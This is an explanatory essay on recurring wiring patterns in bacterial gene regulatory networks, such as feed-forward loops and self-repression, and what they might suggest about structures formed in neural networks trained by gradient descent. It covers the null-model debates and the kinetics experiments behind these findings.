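# What recurring patterns in evolved gene circuits suggest about the structure that optimization produces

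## What is being compared, and why would gene circuits tell us about trained models?

A gene circuit is a group of genes whose protein products raise or lower one another's activity. These circuits determine which proteins a living cell makes, how much of each, and when. Since the early 2000s, biologists have mapped many of them and found the same small wiring patterns again and again, in both bacteria and animals. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, is also a circuit in the broad sense of connected parts that turn inputs into outputs. No person designed its internal wiring either. A training procedure adjusts the numbers that define the wiring until the network performs well. Because of this similarity, some researchers look to gene circuits for clues about what a trained network contains. How useful those clues are depends on why the patterns recur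 in cells, which biologists disagree about.

### How one gene controls another

A gene is a stretch of DNA that specifies a protein. To make the protein, the cell first copies the gene into RNA, a step called transcription, and then uses the RNA as a template. A molecular machine called RNA polymerase does the copying after attaching to the promoter, a site on the DNA next to the gene. A transcription factor is a protein that speeds up or slows down the transcription of particular genes.

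Most bacterial transcription factors have two parts (Balleza, López-Bojorquez and colleagues, 2008, *Regulation by transcription factors in bacteria*). One binds a signal, often a small molecule from the cell's own metabolism, and the other binds a specific DNA sequence. Repressors generally bind to the promoter and block the polymerase, while activators bind a little upstream and help recruit it.

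The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows how this amounts to a computation. It makes large amounts of the proteins for digesting lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose, a better food, is scarce. A repressor blocks the lactose genes until a by-product of lactose binds to it and weakens its attachment to the DNA. An activator helps the polymerase to start, but only when glucose runs low. Because both conditions must hold, the repressor and activator together work as a logical AND.

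Transcription factors also regulate the genes for other transcription factors, which connects the genes into a gene regulatory network. This network can be drawn with a dot for each gene and an arrow from each regulator to each gene it regulates. If either of two factors can shut off a third, the third is abundant only when both of the others are absent, which is how a NOR gate behaves in electronics.

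*Single-Target Regulators Constitute the Minority Group of Transcription Factors* reports approximately 300 transcription factors and more than 4,500 genes in *E. coli*. The cell has only about 2,000 molecules of the core polymerase, fewer than it has genes, so regulation is largely a matter of directing scarce polymerase to particular genes. Balleza and colleagues report that a target gene has two regulators on average, but that probably fewer than ten "global" factors dominate the whole network. *Complexity reduction by symmetry* (2025) starts from about 4,690 genes in RegulonDB, the standard database, and keeps only 1,843 in the regulatory network. Most of the rest encode proteins that regulate nothing, such as enzymes and structural proteins, but some may encode transcription factors whose targets nobody has found yet.

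### Two procedures that build without a blueprint

Natural selection produced the *E. coli* network out of copying errors. Organisms differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Suppose a variant makes up a share *p* of a population and leaves *f* offspring per head, where the population average is *F*. Luck aside, its share in the next generation is

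*p* × *f* / *F*.

A bacterial variant that starts at 1% of the population and leaves 5% more offspring per generation than its rivals will make up half of the population after about 94 generations, or roughly two days if the cells divide every half hour. The layout of its genes doesn't enter this calculation, so a tidy circuit and a tangled one spread equally fast if they yield the same number of offspring. Selection also has to start from whatever already exists. As Solé (2010) recounts, the biologist François Jacob therefore compared it to a tinkerer, in contrast to an engineer, who can begin a completely new design without drawing on earlier ones.

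Gradient descent does the corresponding work for neural networks. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number attached, its weight. A unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. During training, a program feeds the network examples and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how bad the outputs are. Calculus then gives, for every weight *w*, the slope of the loss *L*: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

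new *w* = *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*),

where η sets the size of the step. With a slope of 2 and η at 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02. The program repeats this for all the weights at once, over and over, usually with a small random batch of examples each time, which is why the full name is stochastic gradient descent. Engineers choose the training data, the loss and the general plan of the network. They do not choose what an individual unit will respond to.

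In both procedures, then, the parts change in response to performance. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2025) builds a research program on this parallel. Others have drawn it more loosely. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes the researcher Naomi Saphra, who adapts a famous line about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compares the way a simple training algorithm produces complex mechanisms to the evolution of organisms. Chris Olah, who studies the internal circuits of neural networks, listed many such parallels in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), including that gene networks and neural networks are both graphs of excitation and inhibition. Olah called the piece a rough note and advised taking the analogies with a big grain of salt.

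Frank is just as careful, saying that we mostly do not know how similar the circuits of organisms and machines are, and that no well-developed theory predicts where they must differ. Unlike mutation, gradient descent computes a direction of improvement. This and other differences between the two procedures could matter a great deal.

### The engineer who would not read the circuit

There is an old reason to expect that neither evolution nor training will produce anything intelligible. John Wentworth (2019), in *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, recalls a talk by a synthetic biologist who had evolved an electronic circuit with a genetic algorithm. This is a program that imitates natural selection by scoring candidate designs, copying the better ones and mutating the copies. The biologist showed a printout to a colleague in electrical engineering and asked what the circuit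 did. The colleague refused to analyze it, because it "was not designed to be understandable by humans." The biologist thought the same was true of life, because evolution connects things with no underlying logic, and that scientists could take the pieces apart and simulate the whole without ever understanding it more deeply.

This is a serious position, held by people who engineer cells. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Massively collaborative synthetic biology* (2014), the synthetic biologist Drew Endy opened a talk that year by calling natural genomes nearly impossible to figure out, because they evolved and everything in them is tangled, dependent on context and often unique. He also said that developing a biological way to make one malaria drug, artemisinin, had cost $25 million.

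Wentworth used to agree, but changed his mind largely because of a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon. Alon had already noted "good-engineering" principles in biochemical circuits in *Biological Networks* (2003). In the textbook, he goes further, arguing that evolution tinkers at random yet "converges again and again onto a defined set of circuit elements." His main evidence is the network motif, a small wiring pattern that occurs significantly more often in a real network than in randomized versions of it. One three-gene pattern appears 42 times in Alon's map of *E. coli*, where chance would produce about two.

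Alon's evidence is much better than an anecdote, but it is biased toward circuits that biologists have managed to understand, because those are the ones a textbook of design principles naturally collects. *Auxotrophic and prototrophic conditional genetic networks reveal the rewiring of transcription factors* (2022) notes that even in *E. coli* the regulation mechanisms for more than half of an estimated 304 candidate transcription factor genes remain unclear. Some of those mechanisms may turn out to be simple, but we can't count them as simple yet.

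The anecdote leaves out the details of the circuit, but *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) documents a similar experiment well. Thompson used a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading a string of bits. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone with a 10-by-10 block of cells and no clock. Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 strings were mutated and recombined offspring, mostly of the high scorers. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

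Unlike the engineer in the story, Thompson tried to work out how the circuit worked. He froze cells at constant values and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, and Thompson suspected that they acted on their neighbors through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The wiring had many feedback loops, and the logic gates behaved as clusters of high-gain transistors with continuously varying voltages instead of performing digital logic. Digital designers take pains to prevent this behavior.

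The circuit also had no modules. A module is a group of parts with many connections to each other and few to the outside. In a stronger, functional sense, the group must also do a separable job. Human designers cannot solve the equations for every interaction in a chip at once, so they divide it into modules and restrict how the modules affect one another. Thompson's procedure needed no such restriction because it judged circuits only by their measured performance. Thompson also had a more specific reason not to be surprised, which was that nothing in the way the bit string encoded the circuit favored modules.

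Gene activity in living *E. coli* looks organized very differently from Thompson's chip. In *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain*, Bajpe, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured gene activity in 584 samples of one strain under a wide range of conditions. They used a statistical method to extract 115 sets of genes that rise and fall together, which account for 75% of the variation in the data. The median set has nine genes, and 82% of the genes in these sets belong to only one. However, only 1,385 of the 4,305 genes fall into any set, and the method searches for statistically independent components, so some of the neatness comes from the method. The sets also show which genes act together, which is related to how the genes connect but not the same.

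Thompson's circuit was also more robust to some changes than to others. A system is robust to a change in its parts or surroundings if it still works afterward. The chip worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures it was exposed to during evolution, but its output began to flicker outside that range, at 23.5 °C and 43.0 °C. When Thompson loaded the best design onto a different block of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Selection had favored whatever worked under the test conditions, which had not included running the circuit on a different part of the chip.

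So variation and selection produced a tangle in one case and networks with a good deal of visible order in another. The claim that optimization produces intelligible structure is too broad to be true or false, and so is the opposite claim. It is more useful to know what caused a given recurring structure.

### Four reasons for a structure to recur

A structure is a **task requirement** if every system that can do the task, under stated conditions, must have it. For example, a stool on thin legs needs at least three of them to stand by itself, no matter who built it or how. The conditions matter, since a stool bolted to the floor can stand on one leg. Wentworth reads much of Alon's book this way. For several jobs that cells have to do reliably, such as returning to a baseline after a lasting change in the input, Wentworth concludes that "only a few specific designs work." If that is right,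 the prediction applies to any optimizer. A neural network trained by gradient descent to do the same job under the same conditions must contain one of those designs, because no others work.

A pattern may be common because it has a **selected advantage**, meaning that other structures could do the task, but this one does it better or with fewer resources and persisted for that reason. Wheeled suitcases, for example, hold no more clothes than suitcases without wheels, but they took over because travelers preferred them on the long, smooth floors of airports. Similarly, a gene circuit that responds faster or wastes less protein may leave its owner with more offspring. We should expect such a pattern in a trained model only if training rewards the same thing, which has to be checked. Making protein uses a cell's energy and material, but an extra connection in a neural network adds nothing to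 the loss unless the engineers include a penalty for it. A pattern that spread through cells because it saved resources may therefore have no reason to form in a trained model.

A pattern can also be common because of **search bias**, which means that the process of generating and testing variants reaches some structures more easily than others, whatever their benefit. Many people who choose their own four-digit PIN pick 1234 or a year of birth, although any other number would unlock the phone just as well. This pattern comes from how people think up numbers, and a random-number generator would not reproduce it. In cells, an obvious candidate for a source of search bias is gene duplication, which copies a gene and can copy its regulatory links with it, so certain patterns might multiply without being useful. Thompson's chip is a contrasting case, because its encoding did not make modules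 easier to reach. Gradient descent does not duplicate genes, so a pattern that is common because of duplication supports no forecast about trained models unless separate evidence shows that training favors the same pattern for other reasons.

A **measurement artifact** is a pattern that comes from the comparison, the incomplete data or the measure chosen. For example, a shop that counts visitors only with a sensor on its front door will record nobody coming in at the back, and so will a second shop that does the same. Studies of gene networks risk such artifacts because maps of the networks are incomplete and because a motif counts as common only relative to some null model, the set of randomized networks that stands in for chance. An artifact supports no prediction about another optimizer, but it can easily seem to. Software that counts patterns in a cell's network and then in a trained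 model could return matching results because of an assumption built into the software, even if the two networks had nothing in common.

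## How do we know that a wiring pattern is more common than chance?

The most likely source of artifacts in network motif studies is the null model, because researchers have to choose how random the comparison networks should be.

### Forty loops where two would be expected

The best-known motif is the feed-forward loop, or FFL, in which gene A regulates gene C both directly and through a second regulator, B. *E. coli* has one in its system for digesting the sugar arabinose. CRP, which also activates the lactose genes when glucose is low, switches on the gene for another activator, AraC, and both proteins activate the arabinose genes.

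Milo (2002), in *Network Motifs*, searched for such patterns in a map of *E. coli* compiled by Alon's group. The map has 424 nodes and 519 links between them. Each node is an operon, a run of neighboring genes that the cell copies into RNA together.

Suppose we place the network's 519 arrows at random among its 424 nodes. If a node may regulate itself, there are 424 × 424 = 179,776 places for an arrow, so each place has about a 1 in 346 chance of getting one. Since 424 of the places lead from a node back to itself, we should expect 519/424, or about 1.2, self-regulating nodes. An FFL needs three particular arrows, and there are about 75.7 million ways to choose which nodes play A, B and C, so we should expect 75.7 million × (1/346)³, or about 1.8 FFLs. Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, give a general rule that the expected number is about (links/nodes)³.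 A cycle, in which A regulates B, B regulates C and C regulates A, should turn up a third as often, or about 0.6 times, because six of the eight ways to point the arrows on a triangle make an FFL and two make a cycle.

The real map has 40 feed-forward loops (Alon's textbook gives 42), no three-node cycles and 58 self-regulating nodes. Milo's count of 519 links excludes links from a node to itself. Including them brings the total to 577, which raises the number of self-regulating nodes expected by chance to only 1.4.

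### Letting the hubs keep their links

A network with randomly placed links is a poor model of a cell's gene network because its links are spread fairly evenly. In *E. coli*, a handful of global regulators control a large share of the genes, and these hubs produce feed-forward loops (FFLs) even if nothing favors the loops themselves.

To see why, keep each node's number of incoming links (*in*) and outgoing links (*out*) and shuffle only who connects to whom. With *E* links in total, the chance of an arrow from one node to another is roughly the *out* of the sender times the *in* of the receiver, divided by *E*. Node A needs two outgoing links, B needs one of each kind, and C needs two incoming links. Adding up over all choices of A, B and C gives

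expected FFLs ≈ [Σ *out*(*out* − 1)] × [Σ *in* × *out*] × [Σ *in*(*in* − 1)] / *E*³,

where each sum runs over all the nodes. Fourteen regulators with five targets each add 14 × 5 × 4 = 280 to the first sum. A single hub with 70 targets uses the same number of links and adds 70 × 69 = 4,830.

Milo therefore compared each network with shuffled versions (1,000 of them for *E. coli*) that preserved every node's links in and out. One way to make them is to pick two links at random, swap their endpoints, and repeat until little but the link counts remains of the original. The computer then counts FFLs in every shuffled network and works out the z-score, the distance between the real count and the shuffled average in standard deviations:

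*z* = (real count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

Shuffled versions of the *E. coli* network had 7 FFLs on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Keeping the hubs raises the expected number almost fourfold, but the real network's 40 is still far outside the usual range, with a z-score of 10. Milo called a pattern a motif only if fewer than 1% of shuffled networks had as many copies and at least four copies in the real network shared no nodes with each other.

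Of the 13 possible three-node patterns, only the feed-forward loop (FFL) was significantly more common in *E. coli* than in randomized networks. Of the 199 four-node patterns, the only one was the bi-fan, in which two regulators both control the same two genes. It appeared 203 times, against 47 ± 12 in the randomized networks. For the four-node comparison, Milo et al. also kept the number of each three-node pattern the same as in the real network, so that a larger pattern would not count as overrepresented merely because it contained a common smaller one. The same two motifs were overrepresented in yeast, with 70 FFLs against 11 ± 4 and 1,812 bi-fans against 300 ± 40.

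The neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also had both motifs, though the FFL excess was modest (125, against 90 ± 10 in shuffled versions). Chips built for forward logic had both too, while a group of digital multipliers had the bi-fan but had feedback loops instead of the FFL. Food webs, which record who eats whom, had fewer FFLs than their shuffled versions. Milo concluded that networks for processing information share motifs that networks for carrying energy lack.

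That contrast now looks less secure. In *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, Gorochowski, Grierson and Di Bernardo (2018) found a significant excess of FFLs in all ten networks they tested, including the Little Rock Lake food web, one of the seven food webs Milo studied. The ten also include networks of air traffic, company-style email and votes on Wikipedia. A pattern this widespread is hard to attribute to anything special about gene regulation.

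Z-scores are also hard to compare across networks because they tend to grow with network size. One of Milo's chips has 10,383 nodes and 424 FFLs, with a z-score of 285. *E. coli*'s network has more than twice as many FFLs per node, but its z-score is only 10.

### The same 40 loops, no longer surprising

Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, repeated the *E. coli* comparison and also found 40 FFLs. But their 1,000 shuffled networks had 24.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.3, so a count of 40 would not be unusual in a shuffled network.

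| How the comparison networks were made | Expected FFLs | Standard deviation | z-score of the observed 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 519 arrows placed anywhere (calculated here) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 519 arrows, links per node kept (Milo) | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 577 arrows, links per node kept (Konagurthu and Lesk) | 24.1 | 12.3 | 1.3 |

Both groups describe the same kind of shuffling, and Konagurthu and Lesk got similar results with a second shuffling algorithm. But the two groups' maps have different numbers of links. Konagurthu and Lesk used the 577-link version, which includes the 58 self-links. If those self-links went into the shuffle, they would have inflated the expected count, because shuffling turns them into ordinary links to and from other genes, so regulators end up regulating one another far more than they really do. For example, a regulator with five targets and one regulator of its own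 contributes 5 × 1 = 5 to the middle sum in the formula. If its self-link is counted as one more link out and one more link in, the contribution becomes 6 × 2 = 12. This is inferred from the two sets of methods, but it's the most obvious explanation for the threefold gap.

Konagurthu and Lesk also objected to how Alon's group counted bi-fans. If two regulators share 119 targets, as happens in one yeast map, every pair of those targets forms a bi-fan with them, so this one structure counts as 7,021 bi-fans. They preferred to count it as one large module and to use the name bi-fan only when two regulators share exactly two targets. By that definition, *E. coli* has 17 bi-fans, compared with 17.5 expected by chance. Neither definition is wrong, but the 1,812 bi-fans reported in yeast are not 1,812 separate circuits.

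### Testing the patterns together

People often convert a z-score into a probability by assuming that the counts from shuffled networks follow a bell curve. Fodor, Brand and colleagues showed in *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* that for some patterns they do not. The shuffling can also be unreliable. Four runs on an *E. coli* network, each with 10,000 shuffled versions, gave probabilities for one candidate motif that ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹.

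This matters most when researchers test many patterns. There are over 1.5 million possible six-node patterns, so about one should reach a probability of one in a million by luck, and researchers must tell such flukes from real findings. The *E. coli* FFL is less vulnerable to this problem because it was one of only 13 candidates and Milo took the 1% cutoff directly from the shuffled networks, without using the bell curve.

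The counts of different patterns also depend on one another. In shuffled *E. coli* networks, Fodor and colleagues found a correlation of −0.999 between the number of FFLs and the number of unlinked pairs, meaning two targets of the same regulator with no link between them. With the links per node fixed, almost every pair that gains a link adds an FFL and removes an unlinked pair, so an excess of FFLs and a shortage of unlinked pairs are the same finding.

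An exponential random graph model avoids testing one pattern at a time. It gives every possible network *x* a probability,

Pr(*x*) = exp(Σ θ<sub>A</sub> *z*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)) / κ,

where *z*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) measures how much of pattern A the network contains (it is not a z-score), θ<sub>A</sub> is that pattern's weight, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. A computer looks for the weights that make the real network most probable. If the weight for the FFL comes out clearly above zero, the network has more FFLs than its hubs, its two-step paths and the other patterns in the model would lead us to expect.

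Stivala and Lomi (2020), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, fitted such models to Alon's maps of *E. coli* and yeast. The FFL weight was 2.9 in *E. coli* (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.0) and 2.3 in yeast (0.5 to 4.1). The *E. coli* weight stayed positive when they kept the self-links and gave them their own weight, which is evidence against the idea that including self-links removes the FFL excess. Self-links were clearly more common than chance in *E. coli* but not in yeast.

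The fitted models then served as a stricter null model for the bi-fan. Real networks had far more bi-fans than the variation among 100 simulated networks could explain, even though the simulations matched the excess of feed-forward loops. The simulated networks also had almost no three-node cycles, so the lack of them in real networks needed no further explanation.

The method has its own weaknesses. Models with a plain count of triangles usually fail to converge, so Stivala and Lomi used a smoothed version, which strictly speaking measures the tendency of a two-step path to gain a direct shortcut. They could not fit any model with triangles to the nervous system of the male roundworm.

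### When chance has a layout or a history

Even a perfect calculation of this kind shows only that the wiring is not random in the specified way, and something other than selection may be the cause. *Comment on "Network Motifs"* (Artzy-Randrup, 2004) illustrates this with toy networks. In one, a grid of 30 by 30 nodes, close neighbors were more likely to connect than distant ones. No rule favored any pattern, yet the FFL, the bi-fan and a third motif from Milo's roundworm analysis were all significantly more common in the grid than in 2,000 shuffled versions of it. Neurons in the roundworm also tend to connect to their neighbors. Shuffling removes that tendency and therefore many of the triangles it produces.

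Other toy networks grew one node at a time, with each new node more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links. FFLs were significantly more common than chance when the arrows ran from older nodes to newer ones, but significantly less common when the arrows pointed at random. An analyst who saw only the final wiring might have wrongly concluded that evolution had selected for the FFL in the first case and against it in the second.

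Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. Two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon, also calculated which patterns distance alone would produce. In a large network where links depend only on distance, every pattern with at least as many links as nodes becomes a motif. Most real networks have only some of those motifs, so distance alone predicts motifs that they lack. It also predicts one three-node cycle for every three FFLs, regardless of the number of dimensions or exactly how distance affects links, whereas the full roundworm network has one for every 22.

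This answers the simplest version of the objection well, but Itzkovitz and Alon found that a small change to the model weakens the answer. If links are also more likely to run in one direction, as they might be when signals travel from sense organs in the head toward the muscles, the model comes close to the roundworm's ratios for patterns without two-way links. It still can't account for the large number of two-way links.

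The spatial objection has little force for gene networks, because a transcription factor can find its target anywhere on the chromosome. Artzy-Randrup agreed that a null model based on distance would be unsuitable for them. The objection about growth is more serious, since genomes do grow, largely by duplication of existing genes. Testing it requires a null model that simulates that growth, which shuffling does not do.

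### What the maps leave out

All of these tests take the map as given. Alon's map of *E. coli* covers 116 transcription factors, and the bacterium has about 300.

Links missing at random from the map have little effect on the ratio of actual to expected FFLs. If experiments find each link with probability *q*, they find all three links of an FFL with probability *q*³, so with half the links missing, only one FFL in eight is left. But the number the formula predicts for shuffled networks is also multiplied by *q*³, so the ratio stays about the same and only the statistical confidence drops. This fits Milo's own check, in which adding, removing or rearranging 20% of the links at random did not change the set of motifs in any of the networks.

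Experiments don't miss links at random. A common way to find a regulator's targets is to delete its gene and see which other genes change their activity. If the gene regulates itself, deleting it also removes the activity that would reveal this. In a cycle, every gene affects every other, so it is hard to tell from these changes which links are direct. The effect of a weak link may be too small to distinguish from noise. Maps can therefore show too few loops and weak links. A map of transcription also omits feedback through proteins the cell has already made, which is common in *E. coli*.

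Deletion can also create false FFLs. If A regulates B and B regulates C, deleting A changes C, which can be mistaken for evidence that A regulates C directly. Alon's group guarded against this by accepting only links with evidence that the transcription factor binds at its target. Such errors are harder to prevent in maps built from large automated measurements. Stivala and Lomi cite work showing that treating every value above a cutoff in continuous data as a link can by itself generate hubs and clustering.

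A larger map does not always strengthen the case for a motif. Konagurthu and Lesk analyzed a yeast map with 3,459 nodes, about five times as many as Milo's. It has 997 FFLs, almost the same as the average of 993.5 in its shuffled versions. Of the 997, 961 belong to 114 groups in which the same A regulates the same B and the two share several targets. Among five smaller maps of yeast under particular conditions, only the one for sporulation, the making of spores, had a noticeable excess, with 67 FFLs against 38 in shuffled versions. Stivala and Lomi found their yeast excess in the older map of 688 nodes, so their result does not show whether the larger map has one.

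## What do the common motifs do, and does wiring fix function?

A feed-forward loop works the same way whether a cell has 40 of them or 7, so the argument over null models doesn't settle what the motifs do. To find out, biologists write equations for how protein levels change over time and then measure those changes in living bacteria.

### Self-repression speeds up a gene

Suppose a signal switches on a gene, and let *X* be the concentration of its protein. The cell makes the protein at a constant rate *b* and loses it at a rate proportional to the amount present, *aX*, so

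d*X*/d*t* = *b* − *aX*.

The level stops rising when production equals loss, at *X* = *b*/*a*. A cell that starts with none of the protein approaches that level along the curve

*X*(*t*) = (*b*/*a*)(1 − e<sup>−*at*</sup>),

and gets halfway when e<sup>−*at*</sup> has fallen to 1/2, after a time of ln 2/*a*, or about 0.69/*a*. The production rate *b* does not appear in this half-time. Doubling it doubles the final amount of protein, but the cell takes just as long to get halfway there.

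Most proteins in growing bacteria are stable, so their concentration falls only because the cell gets bigger. A cell doubles in size each generation, which halves the concentration, so a protein takes one generation to get halfway to a new level. The cell could respond faster by breaking the protein down, but this is wasteful. To get halfway five times as fast, it would have to lose the protein five times as fast, and so make it five times as fast to hold the same level.

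Self-repression is cheaper. According to Rosenfeld, Elowitz and Alon (2002), in *Negative Autoregulation Speeds the Response Times of Transcription Networks*, over 40% of the known transcription factors in *E. coli* repress their own genes. In their model, production slows as the protein builds up:

d*X*/d*t* = *b*/(1 + *X*/*k*) − *aX*,

where *k* is the concentration at which the protein halves its own production. If the promoter is strong, *X* soon far exceeds *k*, and the production term is close to *bk*/*X*. Multiplying both sides by 2*X* then gives an equation for *X*²:

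d(*X*²)/d*t* = 2*bk* − 2*aX*².

This has the same form as the first equation, with *X*² in place of *X* and twice the loss rate. The protein reaches half its final level when *X*² reaches a quarter of its final value, which takes ln(4/3)/(2*a*), or about 0.14/*a*. That is 21% of the time a gene without feedback takes.

The speed comes from combining a strong promoter with feedback that represses it. In an example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the promoter would produce 4,000 copies of the protein per cell without repression, but the feedback holds the level at about 200. A gene without feedback would reach that level with a promoter one-twentieth as strong, so its protein would initially build up 20 times more slowly.

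They tested the prediction with two artificial circuits in *E. coli*. In one, the repressor TetR, fused to a fluorescent protein that made its level visible, repressed its own gene. The other made a fluorescent protein without feedback. The cells grew with a chemical that binds TetR tightly and disables it, so the feedback began only once the cells had made enough TetR to use up the chemical. The gene without feedback took one generation to reach half its final level, while the self-repressing gene took about a fifth of a generation. While the chemical was plentiful, the self-repressing circuit was as slow as the other, which is good evidence that the feedback caused the difference.

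Self-repression does not generally speed up switching off, because once production stops, only the loss rate matters. But it can also make protein levels steadier. Wells, in *Gene, regulate thyself*, describes an earlier experiment in which Becskei and Serrano built the TetR circuit and found that feedback reduced variability in the protein level more than threefold. *Negative auto-regulation increases the input dynamic-range of the arabinose system* (2011) reports that self-repression also widens the range of sugar concentrations over which the arabinose genes adjust their output. So even the simplest motif has at least three plausible uses, and we cannot tell from its presence in a map which of them, if any, matters to the cell.

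### Self-activation can give a gene a memory

A protein that activates its own gene can keep the gene on after the original signal has gone. Suppose the protein acts in pairs, so that production depends on *X*². If we measure *X* relative to the level that gives half the maximum production, and choose the unit of time so that the loss rate is 1, the equation becomes

d*X*/d*t* = *sX*²/(1 + *X*²) − *X*,

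where *s* is the strength of production relative to loss. With *s* = 2.5, production equals loss at three levels: 0, 0.5 and 2. The middle one is unstable. At *X* = 0.4, production is about 0.34 and loss is 0.4, so the protein dies away. At *X* = 0.6, production is about 0.66 and loss is 0.6, so the level climbs until it reaches 2. A brief signal that lifts *X* past 0.5 therefore switches the gene on for good, and the cell's present state records something that happened in its past.

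The memory depends on the parameter values as well as the wiring. With *s* = 1.5, loss exceeds production at every level above zero, so the gene always switches off again. If a single copy of the protein can activate the gene, production becomes *sX*/(1 + *X*), and there is only one stable level for any *s*. *Statecharts for Gene Network Modeling* likewise says this kind of locking occurs only when self-activation is very strong compared with the rate of loss.

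Self-activation also slows the response, since production is low until some protein has built up. The PhoB-PhoR regulatory system in *E. coli* activates its own genes but still responds quickly. *Overcoming the Cost of Positive Autoregulation by Accelerating the Response* (2018) attributes the system's speed to two kinds of binding site on the same promoter. A tight site activates the gene when there is little of the regulator, and a weak site represses it when there is a lot.

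Two genes can form a memory by regulating each other. If they activate each other, both stay on or both stay off. If they repress each other, one stays on and keeps the other off, as in the switch that determines whether the virus lambda lies dormant in a bacterium or multiplies and kills it. Such pairs are common in the networks that guide development, where cells have to commit to a fate, but rare in networks that respond to food and stress.

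### The feed-forward loop as a delay

Each of the three arrows in an FFL can activate or repress, which gives eight kinds. An FFL is coherent if the direct path from A to C has the same overall effect as the path through B, and incoherent if the two paths have opposite effects. Two kinds are much more common than the rest. According to the textbook chapter *Analysis of feedforward loops*, 46% of FFLs in *E. coli* have three activating arrows, and 37% are incoherent loops in which A activates both B and C while B represses C.

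Take the coherent loop with three activating arrows, and suppose that C needs both A and B, an AND gate. The cell already contains A's protein in an inactive form, and the signal activates it almost at once. B's protein then builds up from zero toward a steady level *Y*, following *Y*(1 − e<sup>−*at*</sup>). C switches on when B's protein reaches a threshold *K*. Setting *Y*(1 − e<sup>−*aT*</sup>) equal to *K* and solving for the time gives the delay:

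*T* = (1/*a*) ln[1/(1 − *K*/*Y*)].

If B's protein has a half-life of 30 minutes, *a* is ln 2/30, or about 0.023 per minute. With *K*/*Y* = 0.5, the delay is also 30 minutes. It falls to less than 5 minutes if the threshold is a tenth of the steady level, and rises to about 100 minutes if the threshold is nine-tenths of it.

When the signal ends, A becomes inactive and production of C stops immediately, because it requires both active A and enough of B's protein. Existing C protein still takes its usual time to disappear. Because only switching on is delayed, the loop filters out brief signals. In the 30-minute example, a 20-minute signal brings B's protein to only 37% of its steady level, so C never switches on, because that requires 50%.

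Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, looked for this delay in the arabinose genes of *E. coli*, where CRP is A and AraC is B. They added or removed cAMP, the small molecule that activates CRP, and measured the response with a fluorescent protein. For comparison, they used the lactose genes, which CRP controls without an FFL, with the lactose repressor disabled. In the data reproduced in *Analysis of feedforward loops*, the lactose genes had reached about 21% of their final level 20 minutes after the signal started, but the arabinose genes had reached only 4%. Half an hour after the signal ended, both had fallen to about 57%. The delay of roughly 20 minutes is similar to the length of the stray cAMP pulses that occur when *E. coli* moves between growth conditions, so it could be useful for filtering them out.

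That comparison has a weakness, because the arabinose and lactose genes differ in more than their wiring. An experiment on the genes for flagella, the rotating tails with which *E. coli* swims, is cleaner because it compares the same genes with and without B. These genes also have a coherent FFL with three activating arrows, but either A or B can activate C, so the gate is closer to OR than to AND. The predicted timing is then the reverse. C switches on as soon as A does, and when the signal ends, B's protein keeps C on until its level has fallen from *Y* to *K*, which takes

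*T* = (1/*a*) ln(*Y*/*K*).

Kalir, Mangan and Alon (2005), in *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression*, compared normal cells with cells that lacked the gene for B. Both switched on C at about the same time. An hour after the signal ended, the level of C was still 92% of its maximum in the normal cells but had fallen to 68% in the others. The delay in switching off, about an hour, is comparable to the time needed to build a complete flagellar motor, so a short interruption in the signal need not halt construction.

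### The incoherent loop as a pulse and a shortcut

In the common incoherent loop, A activates C right away but also starts producing B, which represses C. The level of C's protein rises quickly, then falls as B takes effect. If B represses C completely, the level returns to zero, forming a pulse. Weiss and colleagues produced such a pulse in *E. coli* with an artificial version of the loop. If the repression is partial, C settles above zero. With suitable strengths of activation and repression, it can return to its level before the signal, which is called perfect adaptation.

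Partial repression also speeds up the response. Suppose production of C begins at a rate *b* and drops to *b*/*F* once B takes effect. The final level of C is then *b*/(*aF*), and if B is not too quick, C first reaches half of that while production is still at full strength, after a time of

(1/*a*) ln[1/(1 − 1/(2*F*))].

With *F* = 1 (no repression), this time is the usual ln 2/*a*. With *F* = 3, it is about a quarter of a generation for a stable protein. As with self-repression, production starts fast and is repressed later. But a transcription factor that represses itself speeds up only its own production and that of genes in the same operon, while an incoherent FFL can speed up any gene.

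Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006), in *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, tested this on the genes for digesting galactose. CRP activates these genes and also activates the gene for their repressor, GalS. When glucose ran out, the galactose genes reached half their final level in 0.34 ± 0.04 generations, rose well past the final level and came back down. The lactose genes took more than one generation to reach half their final level, as did the galactose genes when the cells received a chemical that releases GalS from the DNA. Deleting the main site where GalS binds also removed the speed-up.

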